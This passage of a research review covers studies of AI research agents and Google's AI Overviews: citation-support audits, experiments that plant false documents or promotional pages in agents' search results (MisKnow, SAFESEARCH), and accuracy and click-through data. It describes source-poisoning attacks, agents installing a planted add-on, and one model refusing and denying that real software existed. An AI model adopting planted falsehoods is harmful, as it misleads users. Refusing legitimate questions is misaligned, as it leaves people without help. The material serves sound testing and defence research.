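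Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links and let them revise their answers, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 5–16% to less than 1%, although the program could not classify another 10–20%. A link checker would not catch the problem with the Eastmere claim, however, because that link works. Newer models may invent fewer references. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), deep research agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented none while looking for older papers on calcium binding, but even the best agent missed about half of the papers on the experts' list.

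### Unsupported does not mean false

The council's page has no figure for road deaths in Eastmere, so the claim that they fell by 40% is unsupported. The claim could still be true if, for example, police records show that fall and the report cited the wrong page. Onweller and colleagues give a score of 0 whether or not the claim is true, because their judge fails any claim that the cited page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain. A support rate of 39% therefore does not mean that 61% of the claims are false.

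Hirsch and colleagues found that the component of AI-Q that assembles the final report introduced about 85% of the report's errors. Roughly 31% of that component's errors were statements that its notes did not fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a link or using a note that had no source. The unsupported statements are not necessarily false, since a model can add a correct fact from memory.

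A model can also attach a link to a statement it learned in training. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who studied the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model got the fact from that page.

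A supported claim can also be false. If the council had miscounted the deaths and published a 40% fall, the Eastmere claim would still pass all three checks. These audits assume the cited page is accurate, so they would also pass a report that correctly repeated a false document planted among its sources.

This limits what we can learn from the audits about misleading answers. A support rate treats misplaced links and trivial errors the same as serious falsehoods, and it doesn't measure whether readers believe them. It does show how often readers would be relying on a citation that doesn't support the claim, which is itself a harm when a report is promoted as something anyone can check.

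### Strict judges and missing comparisons

The judges make mistakes. DeepTRACE had people repeat 100 of the support checks, and their answers correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences, and the judge matched the final human label for 76% of them. The people did not always agree with each other either, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as support.

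In a follow-up from the PwC group, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judges tend to accept bad citations or reject good ones. They planted mistakes in a long report, had a person review the correct verdicts, and ran eight models as judges on the report's 624 pairs of claims and citations. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest types of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

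Published support rates may therefore be too low. If the judge in the PwC audit rejected 47% of good citations and accepted no bad ones, GPT-5 Mini's 39% support rate would correspond to a true rate of about 73%, and GPT-5.4's 17% at 150 tool calls to about 32%. The judge can't have been that strict throughout, because it passed 77% of the citations from Claude Opus 4.5. Leung and colleagues also used a single report full of deliberate traps, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary reports. Still, strict judging could explain a large part of the weaker models' failures, though hardly all of GPT-5.4's at 150 calls.

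Long pages may also cause false alarms. Onweller and colleagues showed the judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words, when it assessed the topic. They state no limit for the support check. If the same limit applied there, a fact halfway down a long page would count as missing, and the results would look much like theirs, with high scores for topic and low scores for support. DeepTRACE used the full text of each page but left out about 15% of pages because it could not retrieve them. A statement supported only by one of those pages presumably counted as unsupported.

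Results also differ widely between audits. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which Du and colleagues put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's deep research and 94% for Claude with search. Du and colleagues also created one of the question collections that the PwC group used. The audits used different products, models and rules, so the gap between their results doesn't show that either audit is wrong, but it is a good reason not to quote any single percentage as the rate at which AI citations fail.

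None of these audits applied the same checks to reports written by people. People also misread sources, and their links stop working. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found more than 70% of the web addresses in the Harvard Law Review no longer led to the cited material, although many of those links were years old. Without a human comparison, readers can't tell whether a hurried analyst would beat a support rate of 77%, or even 48%. They can use the audits to compare systems, but not to judge whether they would be better off without them.

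### The models released since the summer of 2026

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published claim-by-claim audit of web research reports from models released since summer 2026. The closest study, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. For quality of evidence, ChatGPT's deep research mode with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude's with Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini's with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.

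These scores combine ratings of each report with comparisons between reports, and the judge looked up only claims that seemed likely to affect the verdict, so the scores are not support rates. When people compared pairs of reports on their evidence, the method agreed with them 59% of the time, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities it measured. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese technology company whose own system came second overall. The scores suggest that the newest products still differ widely in how well they use evidence, but they can't show whether support has risen above the 39% to 77% in the PwC audit.

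Some models do better on the narrower task of backing claims with word-for-word quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested this on clinical claims, Claude Opus 5 attached a citation that passed the quotation check to 98% of its claims, compared with 34% for the much older GPT-4.1 mini. Exact quotations let readers check a claim far more quickly, but readers still have to compare the quotation with the claim, because a report could quote the Eastmere council's sentence about crashes accurately and use it to support the claim about deaths.

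## One false document among the search results: the MisKnow experiment

Citation audits cannot show what happens when a source is false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often deep research systems adopt a false conclusion when a document they can access supports it.

The researchers built a program, MisKnow-Agent, that writes credible-looking documents supporting a chosen falsehood. They inserted these documents into the search results of the agents under test, alongside ordinary web pages, and never put them on the public web.

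### A false answer for every question

The researchers took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a public collection of questions for testing deep research systems. For each task, the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro generated a specific false conclusion. One task asks how to represent an electric field in a chemistry simulation when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a made-up setting, supposedly added in 2024 to the chemistry simulation program Gaussian, solves the problem automatically, and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it.

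DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote up to 60 documents supporting each conclusion. It wrote them as academic papers, news articles, blog posts and social media posts, and attributed them to made-up institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers confirmed against authoritative records that all 100 conclusions were false. Five language models with web search also had to classify each document as misleading. If any did not, MisKnow-Agent revised the document and the models checked it again. In the end, 5,933 documents passed.

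Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source deep research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). The six configurations produced a total of 600 reports per condition. The researchers measured the false-conclusion adoption rate (FCAR), the share of finished reports that endorse the false claim as a conclusion. Reports that only mention the claim or express doubt about it do not count.

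DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which had written the documents and run some of the agents, also judged which reports counted. Its judgments matched those of human readers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports, which reduces the concern that its other roles biased them.

### What one document did

Without any false documents, no report reached the false conclusions. With one false document available, an average of 54.7% did. More false documents added little. The average was 59.5% with two, peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five.

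The paper also reports averages ranging from 40.5% to 85.5% in experiments that allowed up to three documents and varied when or where they appeared.

| Where the agent could find the false documents | Maximum number | Average FCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0% |
| Among the pages it could search | 1 | 54.7% |
| Among the pages it could search | 3 | 61.0% |
| In the first set of search results only | 3 | 40.5% |
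| In later searches, if they matched the query | 3 | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last set of results, just before the write-up | 3 | 85.5% |
| At the front, at the back or spread through one set of results | 3 | 64.5–66.2% |

Timing mattered far more than the number of false documents. When the documents arrived after the last search, every configuration adopted the false claim in at least 77% of reports. An agent that meets the claim earlier goes on to read other pages, which may contradict it or crowd it out.

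Some of the difference between 44.2% and 85.5% may arise because a document that has to match a later query might never appear in the search results. But that can't explain the low rate at the start, when the researchers put the documents directly into the first results.

The difference between the two systems also suggests that crowding out reduced adoption of the early documents more than scepticism did. DeerFlow passes the documents it retrieves to the component that writes the report. WebThinker splits a task into smaller queries, condenses what it reads into notes and drafts the report section by section. When the false documents came first, WebThinker adopted the claim in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3%. When they came last, the figures were 87.7% and 83.3%. If scepticism explained WebThinker's low rate for early documents, its rate for late ones should have been lower too.

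The documents' position in the search results barely mattered. The average was 66.2% with them at the front and 64.5% with them at the back. People tend to favour the top search results, but an agent that reads all ten has less reason to do so.

### Why papers persuaded more than posts

Documents attributed to institutions of high standing produced an average FCAR of 61.0%, compared with 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low standing. The writing instructions kept prose quality the same at every level, so the publisher's name probably caused most of this difference.

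Style had a larger effect. The adoption rate was 61.0% for documents written as papers, 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than coming from a respected institution. However, the styles also differed in length. The instructions specified 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper, 700 to 1,100 for a blog post, 450 to 800 for a news article and 120 to 300 for a social media post. The longer styles had higher adoption rates, so the agents may have responded partly to the amount of detail.

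More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three on a general index of ability, but it had the highest FCAR in WebThinker, at 60%. Intern-S1-Pro, which scores lowest on the index, had the highest FCAR in DeerFlow, at 76%. Qwen3.5-397B, which scores between them, had the lowest FCAR in both.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a Google product. They could not alter its search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. When the documents came from institutions of low standing, the rate fell to 8%. These results show that the problem extends beyond open-source systems. However, a system has some reason to trust a file supplied by its user, so the test is weaker evidence of what Gemini would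 do with a false page it found itself.

### Why a model adopts what it can recognise

The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading. So a model that rejected a document when asked to check it would still rely on that document when writing a report as part of a research system.

The checking model and the research agent had different tasks. The checking model received a single document, with instructions to look up its central claim and decide whether the claim was real. The instructions also warned that such documents often contain forged web addresses. The research agent received a question about electric fields and a document that seemed to answer it, but no instruction to check whether the setting in Gaussian existed.

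The checkers also searched a web that did not contain the false documents, because the researchers had not published them. A checker that looked for the new setting would find nothing to confirm it, but a research agent that ran the same search could retrieve the false document again, or another one making the same claim, and take it as confirmation. Once a claim is in its notes, the agent may also reuse it without returning to the source. Zhu and colleagues saw this in WebThinker's records, where false evidence from early searches reappeared in the final writing.

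The checkers' perfect record should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers revised or dropped any document that a checker accepted. An earlier experiment suggests that models often fail to recognise a bad source even when asked. In *SAFESEARCH*, first released in September 2025, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) added one unreliable website to the search results of various agents. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to screen the results, it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable sites. They describe a "knowledge-action gap", in which a model can identify bad sources but doesn't do so while working on another task. With a detection rate of 44.2%, though, some of the failures must come from a lack of knowledge.

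### Two defences that help only partly

Agents might adopt fewer false claims if they were asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with DeerFlow, which had adopted the false claims in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. In one, they added instructions to the user's question telling the agent to treat information as unverified until reliable sources supported it, and the rate fell to between 37% and 57%. In the other, a second agent searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed the doubtful ones, which lowered the rate to between 20% and 58%.

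Combining the two defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, lowering the rate to as little as 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate with both was 62%, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. It might do better where independent sources outnumber the false one, or worse where many sites have copied the falsehood.

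Dong and colleagues found that a simple warning about unreliable websites had little effect, while screening the results with GPT-4.1-mini cut the rate of unsafe answers by about half. Neither team reports how much true information these defences removed, which matters because removing too much would make the agent less useful.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that problem in a small test about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Even with genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten questions, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. But when the researchers planted pages promoting a made-up add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

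### Why other experiments give different rates

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues tested 17 language models on 300 cases, adding one unreliable website to the end of the first set of search results. The cases covered false information, advertising, bias, harmful advice and instructions planted in web pages to redirect the agent. Rates ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it could decide when to search, to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, when software ran a single search for it.

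These figures are high partly because the researchers kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed it. Dong and colleagues say that the rates measure how susceptible an agent is in a simulation, not how often deployed agents fail.

The comparisons between set-ups are more informative. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe answers fell from 90.5% with the single automatic search to 77.8% when it chose its own searches and 57.4% in a deep research system. Most of the second drop seems to come from searching more. When the model was allowed up to nine searches, it still gave unsafe answers about 74% of the time, but the rate fell to 36.7% when the researchers forced it to use all nine. In the PwC audit, by contrast, longer research made citations less accurate. Extra searching may therefore protect an agent against a single false page but also make it more likely to mix up its reliable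 sources.

False information was also harder to resist than planted instructions. In the deep research system, GPT-4.1-mini failed 77.2% of the misinformation cases and 9.4% of the planted-instruction cases. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in web pages, but a false statement looks much like the information the agent is looking for.

Chen and colleagues found lower rates in June 2026. They asked 13 models 44 questions seeking recommendations for products or services in health, finance, law or consumer technology. They planted pages promoting a particular choice and counted how often the agent recommended it. On average, agents did so 13.4% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.0%, GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8% and Gemini 3 Flash at 31.4%. A single page posing as an institutional source succeeded 14.2% of the time, far below the 54.7% that Zhu and colleagues found with one document.

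The choice of models doesn't fully explain that gap, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro. It gave the planted recommendation 31.8% of the time when three pages backed one another up, but adopted the false conclusion in 60% or 65% of its research reports with up to three documents. The type of question may matter more. A made-up product competes with real ones that the model knows and other pages recommend, while a made-up research finding may have no competitor, because few people publish pages to say that something does not exist. Neither study tested this explanation.

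Both studies found that position in the results made little difference, but their findings differ on whether the number of sources matters. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% to 77% as the number of apparently independent sources increased from one to three. Repeating the same source had no such effect. Gemini Deep Research also adopted more false conclusions with three documents than with one, whereas results for the open-source systems in Zhu and colleagues' study hardly changed.

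Counting only full endorsements also misses weaker effects. In the most elaborate version of Chen and colleagues' test, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the planted choice still moved noticeably towards it. FCAR would not count such shifts in a research report.

A company's cheaper models tended to be easier to mislead than its more expensive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the planted recommendation in 12.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The rate was 20.1% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues warn that users of cheaper models could end up less safe without knowing it. People who can afford only those models would then be more exposed to misleading answers.

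### From a laboratory rate to real reports

The 54.7% applies only to tasks where the search results include a false document that answers the question. To estimate the share of real deep research reports affected, we have to multiply this rate by the share of real tasks whose search results include such a document.

If that share were 2%, a figure chosen for illustration, about 11 in every 1,000 reports would carry the false conclusion (0.02 × 0.547 ≈ 0.011). At 0.2%, about 1 in 1,000 would, and at 10%, about 55 in 1,000.

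The answer also depends on whether meeting a false document means retrieving it. In the main setting, with up to three false documents, the agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the configuration. They adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of those tasks, with an average of 67%. If the assumed 2% refers to tasks in which the agent retrieves a false document, the share of affected reports rises to about 1.3%.

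There seems to be no good measurement of the real share. Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked search results as coming from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow articles) or similarly unreliable sites. That figure can't replace the 2%, because a shallow page may be true, or irrelevant to a report's conclusion. It is also a share of results, not tasks, and a deep research system reads many results for each task.

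The researchers also asked an agent 1,000 health questions, both without search and with search of the real web. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases (4.6%). On inspection, many of these changes made the agent more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, after it had read anecdotes or poor-quality pages. The other changes may have been harmless or even improvements, so 4.6% is not an error rate. Still, the changes show that ordinary search results can make an agent more accepting of such treatments without anyone planting a document.

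### A false blog post on the real web

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran a test on the real web in 2026 with a deliberately silly claim. He published an article on his own low-traffic website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a South Dakota contest that never took place. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*, the claim did not mislead Anthropic's Claude.

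This single demonstration doesn't measure how often such a trick succeeds. The subject was also unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed virtually no interest in it, so the article had little competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival claim to the title, the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue.

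The same weakness affects more serious subjects. Germain told Scientific American that he had found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that came from a scam page and exposed his private key.

eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google has since changed its spam policy to name attempts to manipulate AI answers, although the company says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. A spam policy doesn't address false claims that people spread in good faith, and publishing a correction may not stop AI models from repeating them. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several AI models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both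 before and after it published articles about them.

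## Google's AI Overviews: how often they are wrong and whether readers check

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries that appear above many Google search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages and links to its sources. The model has little autonomy because Google decides which searches get an overview, and the model takes no action beyond answering.

Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites the company's figure of more than 2 billion users. At that scale, even a low error rate means a great many wrong answers. People receive the summaries without choosing an AI product, and some may not realise that a language model wrote them.

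### The New York Times test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews are wrong, and published the results in April 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article, reports that Oumi analyzed 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 4,326 in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

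The searches were questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Jin and colleagues also used. According to Oumi's website, software typed in each question, captured the overview and collected the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the expected one. HallOumi++, a model Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, then checked each statement in the overview against the cited passages.

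Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, one overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Another overview was wrong even though it linked to a good source. It answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

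The percentages are probably based on far fewer than 4,326 overviews. Oumi kept only those whose citations all pointed to exact passages that its software could find, and neither the company nor the newspaper says how many remained. The article mentions 5,380 cited sources, about 1.2 per search, whereas Xu and colleagues collected overviews with about eight citations each.

### Correct answers without full support

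Oumi also counted how many of the correct answers were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked sources did not fully support the overview. The share rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims gives these as percentages of all searches, but the original article applies them only to correct answers. Ungrounded correct answers made up 51% of all Gemini 3 answers (0.91 × 0.56).

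Multiplying the published percentages in this way gives the following breakdown.

| Out of 100 overviews | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

Oumi's own figure for correct and fully supported answers with Gemini 3 is 39%, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. After the upgrade, people were less likely to get a wrong answer, but also less likely to be able to confirm a right one from the links.

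The lack of support is probably less severe than it looks. HallOumi++ was given only the passages that the links pointed to, along with the page's title and address, so a fact from elsewhere on the same page counted as unsupported. One unsupported detail was also enough to fail a whole overview, whereas 67% of individual claims had support. Oumi had people check samples of the verdicts, but the one sample it describes contained only 25 overviews. The company also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it has an interest in finding problems that such models could solve.

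Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that the alternative Google prefers is a fact-checked set containing about a quarter of the same questions, and that Gemini models' scores on this set are within about 3% of their SimpleQA results. Mistakes in the expected answers therefore can't explain most of the errors, although a three-point difference is large relative to a 9% error rate.

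The complaint about realism has more merit. SimpleQA consists of difficult trivia, and the error rate for everyday questions could well be lower. Many searches also have no single right answer to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations with AI search systems and classed only 19.3% of the requests as looking up a fact. The rest asked for things like explanations, recommendations and analysis, where a summary can mislead by leaving things out. The 91% figure doesn't measure accuracy on those requests. It also measures only whether the overview answers the question correctly, so an overview with the right date and three false details would count as accurate.

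### An audit of trending searches

An academic audit by Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis avoids some of these problems by using real searches. They collected their data between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Petrova (2026) covered their paper on 2 November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, and reported that about one in nine claims in the overviews lacked support.

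Each day the researchers took popular and fast-rising searches from Google's public list of trends and ran them in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages, whereas HallOumi++ used only the linked passages.

The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, though some only in broad terms. Another 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, and 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other.

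People checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. Agreement was much higher than in the audits of long reports, possibly because short claims about current events are easier to judge.

The 11% counts unsupported claims, which can be true, so the university's own summary, WashU (2026), is misleading when it calls the figure an "error rate". The summary also calls it an upper limit, which is fair because the researchers' software did not read social media posts or YouTube videos and so counted claims that came from them as unsupported. If those sites supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The temperature on a weather forecast had also often changed by the time the software fetched the page, and the support rate for climate searches was only 48%.

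Oumi found about a third of claims unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. The two teams used different questions and different judges, and Oumi's rule about linked passages was much stricter. Both found that most overviews contain something their sources don't back up. In the university audit by Xu and colleagues, only 41.9% of overviews had full support for every claim. An average overview contains about 13 claims, so even a fairly low failure rate per claim is enough to leave most overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

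Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and even a few bad ones can matter a lot. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes an overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A specialist at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Google replied that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice.

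### How many errors an hour?

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Sims writes that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which is 10% of hourly searches. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, and many don't.

Estimates of the share of Google searches that show an AI Overview vary. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes 50% without giving evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded US volunteers' searches in January and February 2026 and found overviews on about 42%. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report that the Pew Research Center found them on 18% of Americans' searches in March 2025. In the university audit, 13.7% of trending searches showed an overview.

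The table combines each share with the 9% error rate that Oumi found for Gemini 3.

| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by Sims | 571 million | 51 million |
| 50% | Assumed by Chandler | 285 million | 26 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen | 240 million | 22 million |
| 18% | Chapekis and colleagues | 103 million | 9 million |
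| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues | 78 million | 7 million |

The 42% figure suits this estimate best because it is recent and comes from searches people made for their own reasons. Pew's figure is older, and trending searches are often only the name of a team or a celebrity, which rarely triggers a summary. Using the 42% figure gives about 22 million wrong answers an hour, well under half the published figure. This is still consistent with the New York Times's looser wording of tens of millions of errors an hour and hundreds of thousands a minute.

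Even 22 million is a rough estimate, partly because Agarwal and Sen studied desktop Chrome users in one country, whereas the 5 trillion searches come from phones and computers worldwide. The error rate is a bigger problem because it comes from hard trivia questions. If overviews were wrong on 3% of ordinary searches, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 7 million errors an hour. The count is good evidence that errors are numerous, but it is a poor measure of harm because it gives a wrong opening date for a museum the same weight as wrong advice to a cancer patient.

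### Compared with ordinary search

Overviews replace or compete with a list of links, which can also mislead people. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when it had happened. The overview answered that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A Daily Mail headline directly below it mentioned the mystery surrounding that death. The links were better than the summary in this case, but a single case can't show whether that is true in general.

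In August 2026, the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots with web access and the largest search engines. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* explains that they wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For the search engines, they recorded both the links and any AI summary above them. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of the chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out the false premise.

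Chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time and failed outright less often than the search engines did. AI summaries as a group debunked the stories more than half the time but failed outright more often than the search engines. Google's overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The poor result for summaries as a group therefore does not describe Google's alone.

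The definition of failure also differed between AI answers and search links. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story in any way, whereas a page of search results failed only if all the relevant links on it gave false information. A page with one accurate link near the bottom would pass, even though many people would never open that link. This makes ordinary search look safer than it may be. Google objected that many of the "failed" AI responses also gave useful context and links. It added that such questions are rare. That is true of most searches, but it is less reassuring when a false story is spreading.

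With only 30 questions, each one accounts for more than three percentage points, and Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of them. The gap between chatbots and summaries is still interesting because both are language models with access to the web. NPR did not test why the gap exists, but chatbots may search and reason more before they answer, whereas summaries have to appear almost at once.

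Other evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results for the same search, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of the overviews' citations and 41% of the links on the first page. But a source's credibility had almost no relation to whether the overview represented it correctly. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia examined overviews about conspiracy theories. Of those about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that puts shops and services close to people's homes, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers also found flaws in the ranked links.

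### Do readers open the sources?

Google warns under each overview that AI can make mistakes and that people should double-check. Click records suggest that few people check by opening the cited pages.

Chapekis and colleagues analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let Pew monitor their devices. These people made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. When a page had an AI Overview, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

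The 1% figure may be a little low because the researchers counted clicks on no more than three cited links per overview, and they collected the overviews in April by repeating the searches, when the links could have changed. The difference in clicks between pages with and without overviews may partly have another cause. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and someone with a quick question may not plan to open a page anyway. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they do not claim that the overviews caused it.

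Agarwal and Sen can make that claim because they assigned people at random. They recruited 1,065 Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out that the results for that group are hard to interpret. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure.

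On searches that would normally produce an overview, people who could see it clicked through to an outside website 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that never triggered an overview, which is consistent with the overview causing the difference. PPC Land reports that the drop in clicks is 39.8% in the paper's June 2026 revision, up from 38%.

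So overviews cause people to open fewer pages, including pages where they might have discovered a mistake. But people who click less aren't necessarily misled; someone who gets the right answer about how long to boil an egg has just saved time. Neither study recorded whether the overviews were correct, and a reader can sometimes catch an error without clicking, as Punwasi did when he saw the headline underneath.

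People whose overviews had been removed rated the ease of finding information and the quality of the results about the same as people who still had them. The ratings might have differed if overviews had been saving people a lot of trouble or obviously misleading them. But people can't report errors they don't notice, so similar satisfaction ratings don't show whether the overviews were accurate.

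### Citations that persuade without supporting

Links could affect how much people trust an answer even if most people don't open them. Miroyan and colleagues looked for signs of this on a public website where people typed in a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers gathered 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that the answer with more of that feature tends to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, so people tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

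The researchers then used a language model to check whether each citation in about 800 conversations supported its claim. Each additional unit on the study's scale multiplied a response's odds of winning by about 1.33 for supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (0.273). People seem to have favored responses with citations almost regardless of whether the cited pages supported the claims.

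This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many irrelevant citations might also have been better written or more detailed, and voters may have liked them for that. Nor does a vote for an answer prove that the voter believed every claim in it. But the result fits the concern that Nakano and colleagues raised about WebGPT's citations. A developer who trained a system on votes like these would reward it for adding links, whether or not the links supported its claims.

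Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which reading AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. The shift alone is not evidence of harm, because an accurate summary can change someone's mind for good reasons. But it suggests that people don't just skim the summaries without taking anything in.

Some people see far more overviews than others. In the university audit, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and depend more on the answer, but they did not study the searchers. Agarwal and Sen found some signs that overviews reduced clicks more among older people and people comfortable with AI tools. If the people who see the most overviews are also the least likely to check them, they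 would be misled more often than others, but none of these studies measured both.

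## How closely people supervise agents: Anthropic's usage data and the EU's oversight rule

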